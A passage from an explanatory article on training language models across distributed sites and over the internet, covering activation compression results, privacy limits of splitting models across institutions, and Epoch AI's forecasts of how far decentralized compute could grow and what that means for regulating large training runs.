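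They combined this with SparseLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model. Eight replicas, each split into four stages, trained on 10 billion tokens and merged every 50 steps. The table gives the final loss when all replicas compressed their activations, and when half did while the others ran as ordinary full replicas.

| Reduction in activation traffic | All replicas compressed | Half the replicas compressed |
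|---|---|---|
| none | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 87.5% | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 99.0% | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 99.9% | 3.07 | 3.00 |

Mixing compressed and uncompressed replicas helps because compression pushes the compressed replicas' updates in the same wrong direction, and averaging them with uncompressed updates dilutes the error. This suits a federation in which large centres each hold a full replica and small centres share one. The benefit disappeared when replicas exchanged gradients at every step, and the mixture then did slightly worse than compressing every replica.

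Obeidi and colleagues call the drop in quality modest, but perplexity rises by 11% at 87.5%, and the loss rises more than twice as much as it did in the tuned DiLoCo comparison when training was split among eight replicas at a similar model size. The increase in loss grew with model size, from 0.07 at 178 million parameters to 0.11 at 512 million and 0.16 at 1 billion, though the largest model also had fewer replicas, smaller batches and shorter passages.

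Training on more text can make up some of the difference. With 20% more tokens, the 512-million-parameter model reached 2.78 with all replicas compressed and 2.75 with half compressed, against 2.73 for the uncompressed model on the original budget. That trade makes sense where small sites could not otherwise take part. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages, links of 0.1 to 1 Gbit/s between stages were enough for more than 97% utilisation. The actual training runs went up to only 1 billion parameters and did not use slow links.

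The largest model trained by splitting its layers over the internet had about 8 billion parameters. Pluralis Research trained it with activations compressed up to 100-fold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Splitting a replica across sites has a serious drawback for institutions with private records, because each site in the group sees the others' text. Every site must know which tokens the group is processing in order to add back the missing part of the embedding. The method can help universities pool small clusters to train on public text, but hospitals could use it only among sites already allowed to share records.

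### How far the computing could grow

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to stop much larger runs. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit values. Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit values and sending a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times as large over the same links, and that overlapping communication with computation would roughly double that size. Covenant-72B has since achieved most of the eightfold increase.

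Computing power is the larger obstacle. In December 2025, the largest models pretrained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used by internet-based projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the leading companies. Epoch AI calculated that internet-based training would catch up in 2031 if both trends continued.

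Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long, and uses two earlier networks to estimate how much computing volunteers or paid participants might contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. The Bitcoin network has attracted about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy a data centre able to train a leading model of 2025. The two cases suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would take three to six years at the current rate.

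The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest single data centre held less than 2% of them, but a training run can use only chips whose owners are willing to lend them. The companies with the most chips can afford to build data centres, which train more efficiently, so Epoch AI expects internet-based training to remain the work of smaller firms. It does not expect these firms to assemble as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

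Covenant-72B suggests that the gap may be wider and the growth slower than these estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the network that trained it ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The run's published batch sizes and round times imply about 8 × 10¹⁶, less than a tenth of that. Training the model took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 some 15 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate the gap would not close.

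Adding participants also brings diminishing returns. Going from one replica to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 replicas gives a factor of 6. A federation of institutions would rarely have more than a few dozen silos, so it would avoid most of this loss, but its total compute would be limited to those silos' chips.

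The forecast also matters for regulation. Many proposals for monitoring AI depend on finding large training runs, which is easy as long as those runs need a few enormous data centres. Epoch AI therefore treats internet-based training as a limit on how small a model such rules could cover.
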